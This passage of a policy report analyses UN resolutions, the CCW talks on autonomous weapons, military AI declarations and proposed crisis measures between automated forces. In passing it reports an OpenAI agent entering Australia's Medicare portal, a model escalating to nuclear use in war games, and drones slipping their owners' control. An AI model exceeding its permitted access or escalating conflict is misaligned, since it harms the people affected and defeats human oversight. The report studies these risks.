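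### Resolution 80/23

Mexico led an attempt to cover the whole system. It put forward a draft resolution in October 2025 with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, none of which has nuclear weapons. Other countries had tested nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan and Kiribati. The General Assembly adopted the text on 1 December as resolution 80/23.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) makes three requests and puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026:

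- "Human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI.
- Published national policies from the nuclear powers which confirm that these systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and which explain how this works in practice.
- Work in disarmament bodies on common understandings and measures to build confidence.

The first request does not depend on a definition of AI. Perimeter would probably fall outside a rule limited to trained software, but it is certainly a nuclear command system. However, the resolution does not define control or oversight, so an officer who watches a screen with no other source of information might count as overseeing the system. Mennesson and Harjani regard the lack of definitions as one of the main problems still to solve.

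The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the First Committee, where states negotiate disarmament resolutions, had earlier voted 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states supported the resolution.

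Their reasons differed. Mennesson and Harjani report that France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the resolution ignored the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command systems, and that China reasoned similarly. The objection is accurate, since the only benefits the resolution mentions are for disarmament, such as better verification. Three of these states had already promised human control over everything critical to a nuclear decision, and the resolution could have acknowledged some benefits to command systems without requiring them to weaken that promise. A sentence about better warning of attacks might have won over a few of these states, or at least removed their best argument.

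Russia considered it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. Those powers know their own systems best and could talk about them more freely in private, but they have not started such talks, which weakens Russia's objection.

Pakistan wanted the text to cover risks beyond those in command systems, and complained that it overlooked differences in how the nuclear powers run their forces and how much they disclose. The complaint is fair, because Pakistan's arsenal is smaller and easier to attack than that of the United States, so Pakistan would give away more by describing its procedures. India's abstention was not a rejection of human control either. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) finds the same basic belief in human control in a statement India made to the Conference on Disarmament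 in 2026.

### What followed in 2026

The NPT review conference did not address AI and nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). The conference was an obvious place to build on the 2022 paper, because the paper's three sponsors had presented it to the previous review conference.

Resolution 80/23 put the subject back on the First Committee's agenda for the autumn. In Madrid on 3 November, Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, was still promoting his country's initiative to require that humans take part in every decision to use weapons of mass destruction. Luna (2026) reports his remarks in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* but mentions no new vote. Velasco's summary was narrower than the resolution because it covered only the decision to use the weapons.

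On 4 December, the 75 countries that have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons made a more specific call for nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The countries that agreed on the wording therefore have no nuclear command systems to change.

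The states that have nuclear weapons have talked very little with one another about AI's role in controlling them. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and the Lima understanding came six months later, but there is no public sign that it led to regular talks on nuclear command. The United States and Russia have even less to build on, because New START, the last treaty that limited their arsenals, expired early in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to the December conference, urged the five NPT nuclear powers to "launch technical talks" on reducing the risks of AI in nuclear systems and in systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, which suggests that such talks were not already under way.

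### Whether warning systems need more AI

American commanders want AI mainly because their staff have too much data to read. In October 2024 the head of US nuclear forces said that AI would give "decision advantage" and improve deterrence, but insisted that it must never make the decisions. Even some supporters of limits accept part of the argument for AI. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, acknowledged that AI might identify threats more accurately. But he warned that its speed could leave people less time to deliberate.

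Both effects are possible, and which is stronger depends largely on how officers check the software's results. Suppose a missile will land in 12 minutes. Without the software, officers need 8 minutes to assess the alarm and brief the president, which leaves 4 for the decision. If the software cuts those 8 minutes to 3, the president has 9. If the officers then spend 4 minutes comparing the result with evidence the software did not use, the president has 5, only one more than without the software. Commanders would be tempted to skip the check because it takes 4 of the 5 minutes the software saves.

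Nobody can test the software on real nuclear attacks, so its reliability is uncertain and skipping the check is riskier. Mennesson and Harjani also warn that an enemy could tamper with the training data to make the program ignore a particular threat, and that this might not show until a crisis. The Arms Control Association adds that speed could weaken human oversight of war plans as well as of decisions. A leader in a crisis mostly chooses from plans that others wrote months earlier, so a mistake in one of them could be very hard to notice in a few minutes.

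The most convincing use of AI in early warning is to check for false alarms. A program that compared the display with the raw sensor data might have flagged the random missile counts on US warning displays in June 1980 within seconds. It could also mistakenly dismiss a real attack. That would be terrible, but a country with nuclear-armed submarines at sea could still retaliate, whereas launching in response to a false alarm would start a nuclear war. The trade-off is harder for a country whose weapons might not survive a first strike.

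Software that looks for intruders in a communications network or predicts when a part will fail is less objectionable, as long as it cannot block or alter orders. A complete ban on AI in nuclear command would rule out these uses for little benefit. A more direct way to deal with the danger would be to require people to check any alarm against separately processed evidence before they report it to a leader as confirmed.

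### What outsiders could check

The resolution's request for published policies is useful partly because anyone can check whether a government has published one. It is much harder for a rival to check whether the government follows it. The Soviet Perimeter system had its own rockets and bunkers, yet it was in service for about eight years before Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, described it to the public in 1993. A change in warning software would be even harder to detect, because nothing would be visible in satellite images.

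A government could invite foreign officers to a command post and show them that people have to act before a missile can fire. This would reassure them about the launch itself, but not about whether those people receive any evidence that the software has not filtered. No nuclear power is likely to open its warning software to a rival, because the rival could look for ways to deceive the software. A country's own legislators and auditors could learn more, since they can ask to see secret procedures and records of military exercises. They could find out, for example, how often officers in exercises rejected a false alarm that the software had presented as real.

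## International talks on autonomous weapons and military AI

Few nuclear-armed states have made any commitments on AI in their command systems. Far more governments have joined talks on autonomous weapons, which began over ten years ago under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 treaty restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

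In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group, which met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. It officially adopted its report on Friday 4 September 2026, though the chair proposed that evening to "stop the clock" and the delegates finished after midnight.

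### What the experts agreed

The agreed elements begin with a working definition, which covers a system capable of identifying, selecting and attacking a target without human intervention. In a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair stated for the record that the group understood this to depend on what the system can do, regardless of what it was built for. A Phalanx gun would therefore apparently count even while a sailor approves each shot, because it also has an automatic mode.

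The definition excludes weapons that attack a specific target, or a "specific group of targets", that people have chosen. The CBU-105 bomb would probably fall under this exception if planners had picked out a particular column of vehicles, but a Harpy that searches for any radar in its library would not. The chair explained that a weapon counts as autonomous if people choose only a class of targets and the system selects which objects to hit.

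Some states saw the exception as a loophole. Earlier that week, Ireland had argued that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer and further the weapon travels (United Nations, 2026). Brazil wanted to tie the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh and Panama preferred the words "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to choose every target in the group. The chair kept the original word order, and his explanation set no limit on how long before an attack people could make their choice.

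The rest of the text, as the chair summarised it a week later in another United Nations transcript, does four things:

- It applies the laws of war to these weapons, with related prohibitions.
- It requires control and human judgement, and specifies how people exercise them.
- It lists measures to reduce risks during a weapon's life.
- It contains measures on responsibility and accountability.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft that the group had reached by December, banned the use of autonomous weapons in three cases: if the weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, for example because it is inherently indiscriminate; if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as that law requires; and if the attack is aimed at civilians. These bans mostly restate existing law, and they probably survived later revisions, since neither the chair nor the campaigners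 reported their deletion.

The same draft listed five ways to keep people in control:

1. A responsible chain of command runs the weapon, and a person assesses the legal obligations.
2. The people responsible can anticipate and control its effects, partly through limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
3. The software cannot significantly change the mission's parameters without a person.
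4. People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
5. The weapon stays inside a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The July 2026 draft did not include the fifth measure. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the final session, urged states to keep the other four. States probably kept all four in some form, although the final text no longer includes the ethical considerations that were part of the first.

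These measures deal best with one of the five conditions a supervisor needs, the ability to stop the weapon. None of the drafts sets a minimum time for judging a target, and a limit on a mission's duration does not provide one.

### What the text lost

| Subject | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | States "shall refrain" | Kept | Deleted |
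| Design and development | Covered | Kept | Deleted |
| Use only against military objects | Required | Deleted | Apparently not restored |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Kept | Deleted |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not mentioned | Added | Deleted |
| Law that human control must serve | International law, especially the laws of war | Same | Laws of war only |

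The last column relies largely on Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which attributes the weakening to "certain states, including Russia and the United States". Austria also complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Neither account shows which government asked for which deletion.

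On 3 September, the chair explained to delegates why he cut the paragraph on making and transferring weapons, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). He said some of them would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. He left the subject to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the cut but accepted it.

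Dropping the paragraph may matter more than it seems. Once a state has bought thousands of drones that it cannot lawfully use, only its own commanders can keep them on the ground in a crisis. A limit on acquiring them would take effect much earlier, and outsiders could sometimes check compliance by counting weapons, even if they cannot inspect the software.

The December draft asked states to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limits. In September the chair also changed this requirement, so that states need only ensure that people *can* understand them, on the grounds that understanding is hard to guarantee. An army might meet the new version by providing a good manual, even if the officer on duty had not read it.

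Losing "predictability" and "reliability" looks worse, because a person needs a fair idea of what a weapon will do to judge whether to launch it. But some delegations objected that these terms have no agreed meaning in the laws of war. The objection is reasonable for "explainability", since engineers disagree about what counts as explaining a neural network's output. It is weaker for reliability, which armed forces routinely measure. The text could have asked states to set an acceptable error rate for each mission and test weapons against it.

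None of this is legally binding. France reminded delegates that the group was not writing a treaty. Türkiye is not a party to the 1977 protocol that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks. It stated for the record that "must" in the report refers only to obligations each state already has.

### How states read "control"

The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the end, the chair and Türkiye were speaking of "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had asked for the word "human" to apply to both. Under the later wording, a government could argue that a program that keeps a drone inside a set area provides the control, and that an officer's decision to launch the drone provides the human judgement.

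States would probably disagree about a drone that searches 100 square kilometres for six hours and attacks any vehicle that matches its target library. Bangladesh told the group that human control should extend to choosing the specific targets, so it would presumably reject this drone. Türkiye said that the text does not require constant direct control or rule out autonomous functions within a mission that a person has authorised, so it would probably accept the drone. Russia would leave the decision to each state.

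All three joined the consensus, so the agreement on human control is mostly an agreement on a phrase.

### What the Red Cross would add

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes the laws of war and helps victims of war. It called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations and asked for two additions in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

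The first is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, including weapons that a person sets off by coming near. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would reliably spare civilians, the wounded and soldiers who are surrendering. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire these weapons.

The second would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects are lawful targets only temporarily. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be taking children to school by the afternoon, and a weapon launched in between would not detect the change.

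The ICRC also wants to keep the limits on duration, area and number of attacks. If objects that fool the software turn up at a steady rate, the expected number of mistakes grows with the area searched multiplied by the time spent searching. A 24-hour patrol over 200 square kilometres would meet 480 times as many such objects as a half-hour patrol over 20 square kilometres, because it covers 10 times the area for 48 times as long. A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage if the other limits fail, for example by stopping one faulty program from firing all of a drone's missiles.

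The two additions would seriously restrict armies at war. Much of the fighting in Ukraine, for example, is against infantry and ordinary vehicles, which an autonomous drone could not attack under these rules. People inside a tank or a warship could still be killed despite the ban on targeting people. But the ban would rule out the weapons most likely to mistake a civilian for a soldier, and it is easier to state clearly than "meaningful human control".

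### The Review Conference of November 2026

At a conference in Geneva that began on 16 November, the CCW's parties had to decide what to do with the agreed elements. Support for a treaty had grown. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign coalition, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate, including 66 parties to the CCW. By September there were 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, a narrow majority.

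Countries put forward competing plans. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), an Irish-led coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, proposed that experts negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. The expert group had taken three years to hold 30 days of meetings. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pushed at the conference for a binding treaty within a year.

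The United States preferred voluntary norms and wanted to leave controls largely to individual states. Russia took a harder position. In September it had told the other parties that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, saying that existing law already covers these weapons and that the weapons could even make it easier to respect that law. Lex International, a Geneva group that supports a treaty, also counts India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

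Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, published by Lex International, describes how the proposed task became weaker during the week:

| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates understood |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
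| Saturday, about 2 am | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 am | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" until both were removed. Its delegation said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The conference ended just before 5 am on 21 November.

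The experts have two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an instrument. According to Jurist, states will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the experts finish drafting it. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

Both views have some merit. The group's previous task was to list elements, and its new one is to write the instrument itself, so it can continue from the September text. Delegates could draft the same sentences whether they call the work negotiating or elaborating. The treaty's supporters lost more by making their concessions without settling the legal form. Russia and the United States can take part until 2028, weaken the text, and still refuse to make it binding.

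The consensus rule makes this outcome likely even without determined opponents. If each of the 128 parties had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28). Real governments influence one another, which can raise or lower the odds of agreement, but a proposal that several major powers openly oppose has practically no chance.

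### The General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single country can block its resolutions, but they do not bind states. It has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The latest one won 163 votes in committee in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In December 2024, 166 states voted for that year's resolution.

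Voting for such a resolution is a much weaker commitment than promising to accept a treaty. Halfway through the November conference, the same campaign counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. That is half of the UN's members and far more than the 76 in September, though being open to negotiations is a looser test than supporting them.

The UN General Assembly's resolutions have a wider scope than the CCW text. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, adopted on 1 December 2025, affirms that the UN Charter, human rights law and the laws of war all apply to these weapons. The first resolution in the series, from 2023, also expressed concern about an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict.

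A separate resolution deals with military AI in general, including software that only gives advice. Klare reports that the 2025 version provided for a three-day meeting of states in 2026 to discuss the dangers and possible next steps, and asked the UN's disarmament office to summarise the discussion for the Assembly that autumn. The United States, which had voted for a similar text in 2024, voted against this one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. It warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance of AI.

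That objection does not fit the text well, because the text mainly set up a discussion. But the American government may reasonably worry that discussions lead to rules. The CCW talks on autonomous weapons also began as informal meetings, and twelve years later most of the parties want a treaty.

### Declarations and summits

Only a few years ago the United States was leading the effort to agree on voluntary rules. In 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They promise, among other things, to:

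- have senior officials oversee uses of AI with serious consequences
- train staff to understand a system's limits and to avoid automation bias
- test each system for its specific, well-defined uses
- build in ways to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

The Declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it would apply to Maven. Its promise about automation bias covers the kind of overreliance that reportedly contributed to the strike on the school in Minab. The United States made that promise more than two years before the strike, but no outside body was responsible for checking whether US headquarters kept it.

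An early version of the Declaration, from February 2023, also called for human control over all actions critical to nuclear decisions. The United States dropped that passage, the commitment most directly concerned with escalation, before other countries formally endorsed the Declaration in November.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, usually called REAIM, which bring together governments, companies and researchers. Support for their closing documents has fallen:

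| Summit | Result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action, about 60 states | Supported | Supported |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action, 61 states | Supported | Did not |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Declaration, 35 of 85 states | Did not | Did not |

The Seoul blueprint listed miscalculation and escalation among the risks and included the language on nuclear decisions that had been dropped from the Political Declaration. The figures for A Coruña come from Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*, which names Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine among the signatories.

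A shorter list of signatories would matter less if it still included the countries most likely to confront each other. Without the United States and China, the summits can at best prepare other governments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* argues that this is a reason to continue them. Middle powers could use the summits to agree on rules for military AI and to train officials from states with little expertise, which the Political Declaration's members had partly taken on. The training is worthwhile because many of these states will buy autonomous weapons rather than build them and may have few engineers of their own to test the seller's claims.

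### How much of this concerns escalation

International law has separate rules for when a state may use force and how it may fight. The first set is mainly in the UN Charter. The second set, the laws of war, protects civilians and wounded or captured soldiers, whichever side started the fighting. The CCW is part of the laws of war. Its full name refers to weapons that are "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects", and a weapon can start a war without fitting either description.

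In the earlier example, an autonomous drone destroys a rival's radar near a disputed coast in peacetime. The radar is military by nature, and there may be no civilians for miles. The drone might have stayed inside its area, attacked only once and obeyed an order to shut down afterwards. It could have satisfied every control measure in the December draft and both of the ICRC's additions, but it would still have broken the Charter's ban on using force and might have started a war.

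One of the September deletions therefore matters more for escalation than it appears to. The earlier drafts linked human control to international law as a whole, including the UN Charter. An officer who had to ensure that an attack complied with all of it would have to ask whether the country was entitled to use force at all. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted text refers only to the laws of war. The chair's summary referred slightly more broadly to "international law applicable in armed conflict", but that wording also presupposes a conflict.

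Some of the measures would reduce the danger anyway. A drone that may search only a small area for half an hour is much less likely to meet a neighbour's patrol, and a cap on the number of attacks makes it easier for a victim to believe a single strike was a mistake. The proposed ban on targeting people could also help, if governments respond as mildly to losing only machines as the wargame teams did. But the limits would have to be strictest in peacetime and near borders to serve these purposes, and the drafts do not set different limits for those conditions.

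The CCW talks also leave out most of the other routes to war, such as a false warning, bad advice to a president or an AI agent in a foreign network, because these do not involve an autonomous weapon. The Assembly's work on military AI and the REAIM summits cover some of these, but only in general terms. The Swedish arms and conflict research institute SIPRI (2025) thinks states may be missing an opportunity to align the discussions on autonomous weapons and military AI.

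One argument for keeping the CCW's agenda narrow is that nearly every government says it wants to protect civilians, whereas talks on strategic stability raise the question of who gains a military advantage. A broader text would have given Russia and the United States more to object to. But protecting civilians and maintaining strategic stability can also support each other. Bangladesh told the experts that arms control is rarely an act of goodwill and that states accept limits that serve their own security, and it called early negotiations "prudent strategic risk management". Russian and American generals have more reason to listen to that argument than to an appeal to ethics.

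### Whether to leave the consensus forum

After the conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about limiting these weapons would have to do so outside the CCW. The CCW's record supports this. It has not restricted a new kind of weapon since the 1990s, and its last protocol, from 2003, covers clearing explosives after a war. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines went outside the CCW and signed their own treaty in 1997. Others did the same for cluster munitions in 2008.

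A third way is to go through the General Assembly. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that worked by consensus. Days later, its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Since 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, a majority there for starting negotiations seems achievable, although some of those states may not support negotiations.

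A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could include provisions that opponents removed or refused, such as the ban on targeting people. It could also influence countries that don't join. The United States never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines but stopped using them almost everywhere for many years, partly because its allies had given them up. Arms companies that sell to many countries might also design their drones to the stricter standard.

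Russia argues that discussing the subject in another forum would be counterproductive, but this is not very persuasive from the state that blocked the mandate. Britain gives a better reason for staying with the CCW, which is that it brings together legal, military and technical experts, including those of countries that have the weapons. The September text is weak, but the United States, Russia and China all accepted its definition, and a treaty without them could not have secured their agreement.

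Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, announced in 2025 that they would leave the mine treaty because they wanted mines for their own defence. Countries in the same position might not join a ban on autonomous weapons that Russia had rejected, or might leave it in a crisis, when it was needed.

The choice therefore depends partly on the aim. A treaty among a hundred states could protect many civilians, because it would restrict the weapons those states use and sell in any war. It would do much less to prevent a clash between American and Chinese drones, or between Russian and NATO ones, since at least one side would be outside it. A modest rule that both rivals follow would do more to prevent escalation between them than a strict one that binds only other states.

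States could write a treaty outside the CCW and still use the CCW meetings of 2027 and 2028 to get Russia and the United States to accept parts of it, though small foreign ministries would struggle to staff both. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* argues that the debate has been stuck for years because it treats a binding treaty as the only question. Rivals can agree on less than a binding treaty, as Biden and Xi did in 2024 when they settled on a single sentence about nuclear decisions without involving the other 126 parties to the CCW.

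## Proposed measures to stop a crisis between automated forces

Rivals can keep a modest agreement going for decades. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships collided, and their aircraft made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs negotiated it in only two nine-day sessions, with little political attention. The agreement was still in place with Russia in late 2023, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

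### How the 1972 agreement works

The Federation of American Scientists lists its main rules:

- Ships avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and keep a safe distance when they are watching it.
- Crews do not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or light up their bridges.
- Each navy normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.
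- Naval attachés in the two capitals pass on information about incidents, and the two sides meet every year to review the agreement.

Specialists call the proposed steps confidence-building measures, meaning actions that make an unintended war less likely by sharing information or making each side's behaviour easier to predict. The steps do not limit anyone's weapons.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. In 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". Better relations in the 1970s may have helped too. The agreement did not stop deliberate aggression. Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea in 1988.

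### Rules for vehicles without crews

The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement assumes that ships and aircraft have people aboard. In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then collided with it. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) says the pilot's actions would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

A 2014 understanding between the United States and China has similar gaps. It appears to exclude uncrewed warships. Under it, commanders should not shine lasers at people, but it does not mention blinding a drone's cameras or jamming its radio link. Leaving out jamming could be dangerous because a drone that loses its link may start acting by itself.

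Horowitz and Scharre suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). It would set rules for how autonomous vehicles behave near other countries' forces. Governments could also tell each other about deployments in disputed areas and use a hotline during an incident. One advantage of such rules is that other navies can check whether a boat keeps its distance without seeing its code.

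Such rules fail if obeying them puts a force at too great a disadvantage. Under the old rules of naval war, submarines in the First World War were supposed to surface before attacking merchant ships, which exposed them to gunfire. This led to unrestricted submarine warfare. Existing agreements between the United States and China have not ended dangerous encounters either.

#### Where the vehicles may go

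Horowitz and Scharre also consider keeping autonomous systems out of some places, such as demilitarised zones, airline routes and waters that several countries claim. But a government may think that keeping its systems out of disputed waters weakens its claim.

Shugart doubts that the United States and China would accept permanent zones. He suggests that either side could instead announce during a crisis that its uncrewed vehicles in certain types of area would be unarmed. Other navies could sometimes check this by looking at the vehicles. Keeping unarmed vehicles in an area is also safer than replacing them with a crewed frigate, because a collision involving the frigate could kill someone.

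#### How they answer fire

A government could declare that its autonomous vehicles will fire only if someone fires at them first. Horowitz and Scharre call this a "shoot-second posture". If every country adopted it and every sensor worked, no autonomous vehicle would start a fight.

But a sensor can mistake a collision or a searchlight for an attack, and the vehicle would then fire first while following its rule. The other side's vehicles would return fire, so the rule alone cannot stop a flash war. The rule also becomes harder to keep as weapons become more powerful, because a navy that waits for the first salvo of missiles may lose most of its ships.

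A forced pause would address the sensor problem by requiring a person to approve any shot, including return fire. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* includes such a proposal from Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief. Under it, the United States and China would promise that a person will authorise any use of weapons in peacetime and routine encounters. Kahl proposed this in a dialogue between American and Chinese experts that began in 2019. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than trust.

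Software could also impose the pause. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes automated warning systems that can halt an engagement when they detect risk factors.

A navy could lose a drone while waiting for approval, which is acceptable in peacetime. But sailors on a crewed ship could die if missiles are already on their way, so the pause should not apply to a ship's own missile defences. The rule should also require a drone that cannot reach its operator to withdraw without firing, which is the safest option. A rival could exploit this by jamming drones to drive them away, but abandoning a patrol is better than starting a war.

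### Markings and distress signals

Paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast could show that a vehicle has no crew. A commander who knows that nobody is aboard a damaged boat has less reason to retaliate and no sailors to rescue.

Horowitz and Scharre discuss a more ambitious marking that would show how autonomous a vehicle is. This seems much less useful, because a boat can switch between modes, its owner may have reasons to lie, and even operators have misunderstood what their own systems were doing. If people trusted the marking but misread it, it could do more harm than having no marking.

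Shugart also proposes a way to announce that a vehicle has "gone rogue", meaning that its owner no longer controls it. The signal would have to come from the vehicle itself or from its headquarters, and either might detect the problem late. A government could use the signal as cover for a deliberate provocation, but that would give the other side a good reason to disable or seize the vehicle.

### Hotlines and notices of accidents

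Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their first hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Links between the American and Chinese armed forces have been less dependable. Shugart writes that Chinese officials seem to treat these links as a reward for less hostile behaviour, so the links may be unavailable when the two sides need them most.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's announcement, which refers to "SI incidents" (from "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term), and the Chinese government's, which refers to "AI incidents". Neither quoted statement defines an incident. On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

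It is unclear whether this channel would cover a collision between two drone boats. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which would be better suited to a call about such a collision.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information regularly, set procedures for reporting incidents, and review incidents afterwards. They would adapt existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world. One of these is a regular meeting on maritime safety, which U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) last reported hosting in Honolulu on 28 and 29 May. This meeting is a sensible choice because the officers who attend already know how ships get into dangerous situations.

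A hotline helps only if the caller knows what has happened. OpenAI took weeks to find out that its agent had entered Australia's Medicare portal, and a navy that had lost contact with a boat might similarly know little about what it had done. The person who answers also has to know that the call is real. Kahl therefore proposes agreed ways to verify voice and text messages, and a promise not to fake them with AI.

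Advance notice of an event can be as useful as a call afterwards. Kahl suggests that each side announce its exercises with drone swarms, which a rival could otherwise mistake for preparations to attack, and later share what it learned about safety.

### Shared tests

Armed forces could agree on how to test military AI without showing each other the code. Kahl proposes that they exchange testing principles and documents about the testing process. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the same dialogue, wants detailed records of errors, such as a drone misidentifying a target. Investigators could then distinguish errors caused by a model's limits from those caused by problems in its surroundings.

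CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* proposes extending testing to software that advises leaders. Before using such software, each government would check it for bias against particular countries, invented facts, vulnerability to hostile prompts and a tendency to escalate. The tests would need to include deadlines, because they made GPT-5.2 far more likely to use nuclear weapons in Payne's war games.

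Horowitz and Scharre warn that the main drawback of sharing tests is that better testing could also make a rival's weapons more effective. Governments could reduce this risk by sharing tests of whether a drone obeys a recall order or fires at a fishing boat by mistake, since these protect both sides. They could withhold tests of how often it hits a moving warship, which mostly help the drone's owner.

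UN bodies are also working on such measures, but slowly. UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2025) offers a ten-step road map for national and international rules. The secretary-general has asked an advisory board to study confidence-building measures in 2026 and 2027, according to the board's report for the United Nations (2026). The two largest AI powers could move sooner, but RAND researchers argued in 2025 that they will not cooperate without deliberate diplomacy.

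### Why human control is hard to verify

Even if an inspector boarded a drone boat, read its software and confirmed that it could not fire without an officer's approval, the navy could load a different version that evening. If the boat already had one mode that required approval and another that did not, an operator could switch between them without new software or any visible change.

Shugart's longer study, CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), separates what other countries can check from what they probably cannot.

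| Easier to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and behaviour near other ships | Whether a person or a program is in control |
| Lights, markings and radio broadcasts | What the vehicle will do if someone attacks it |
| Weapons on some vehicles | How many small vehicles are in an area |

The most important promise, that a person will approve each shot, depends on two items in the right-hand column. Even a truthful promise may mean little if the person approves shots only as a formality, which Sun warns is common.

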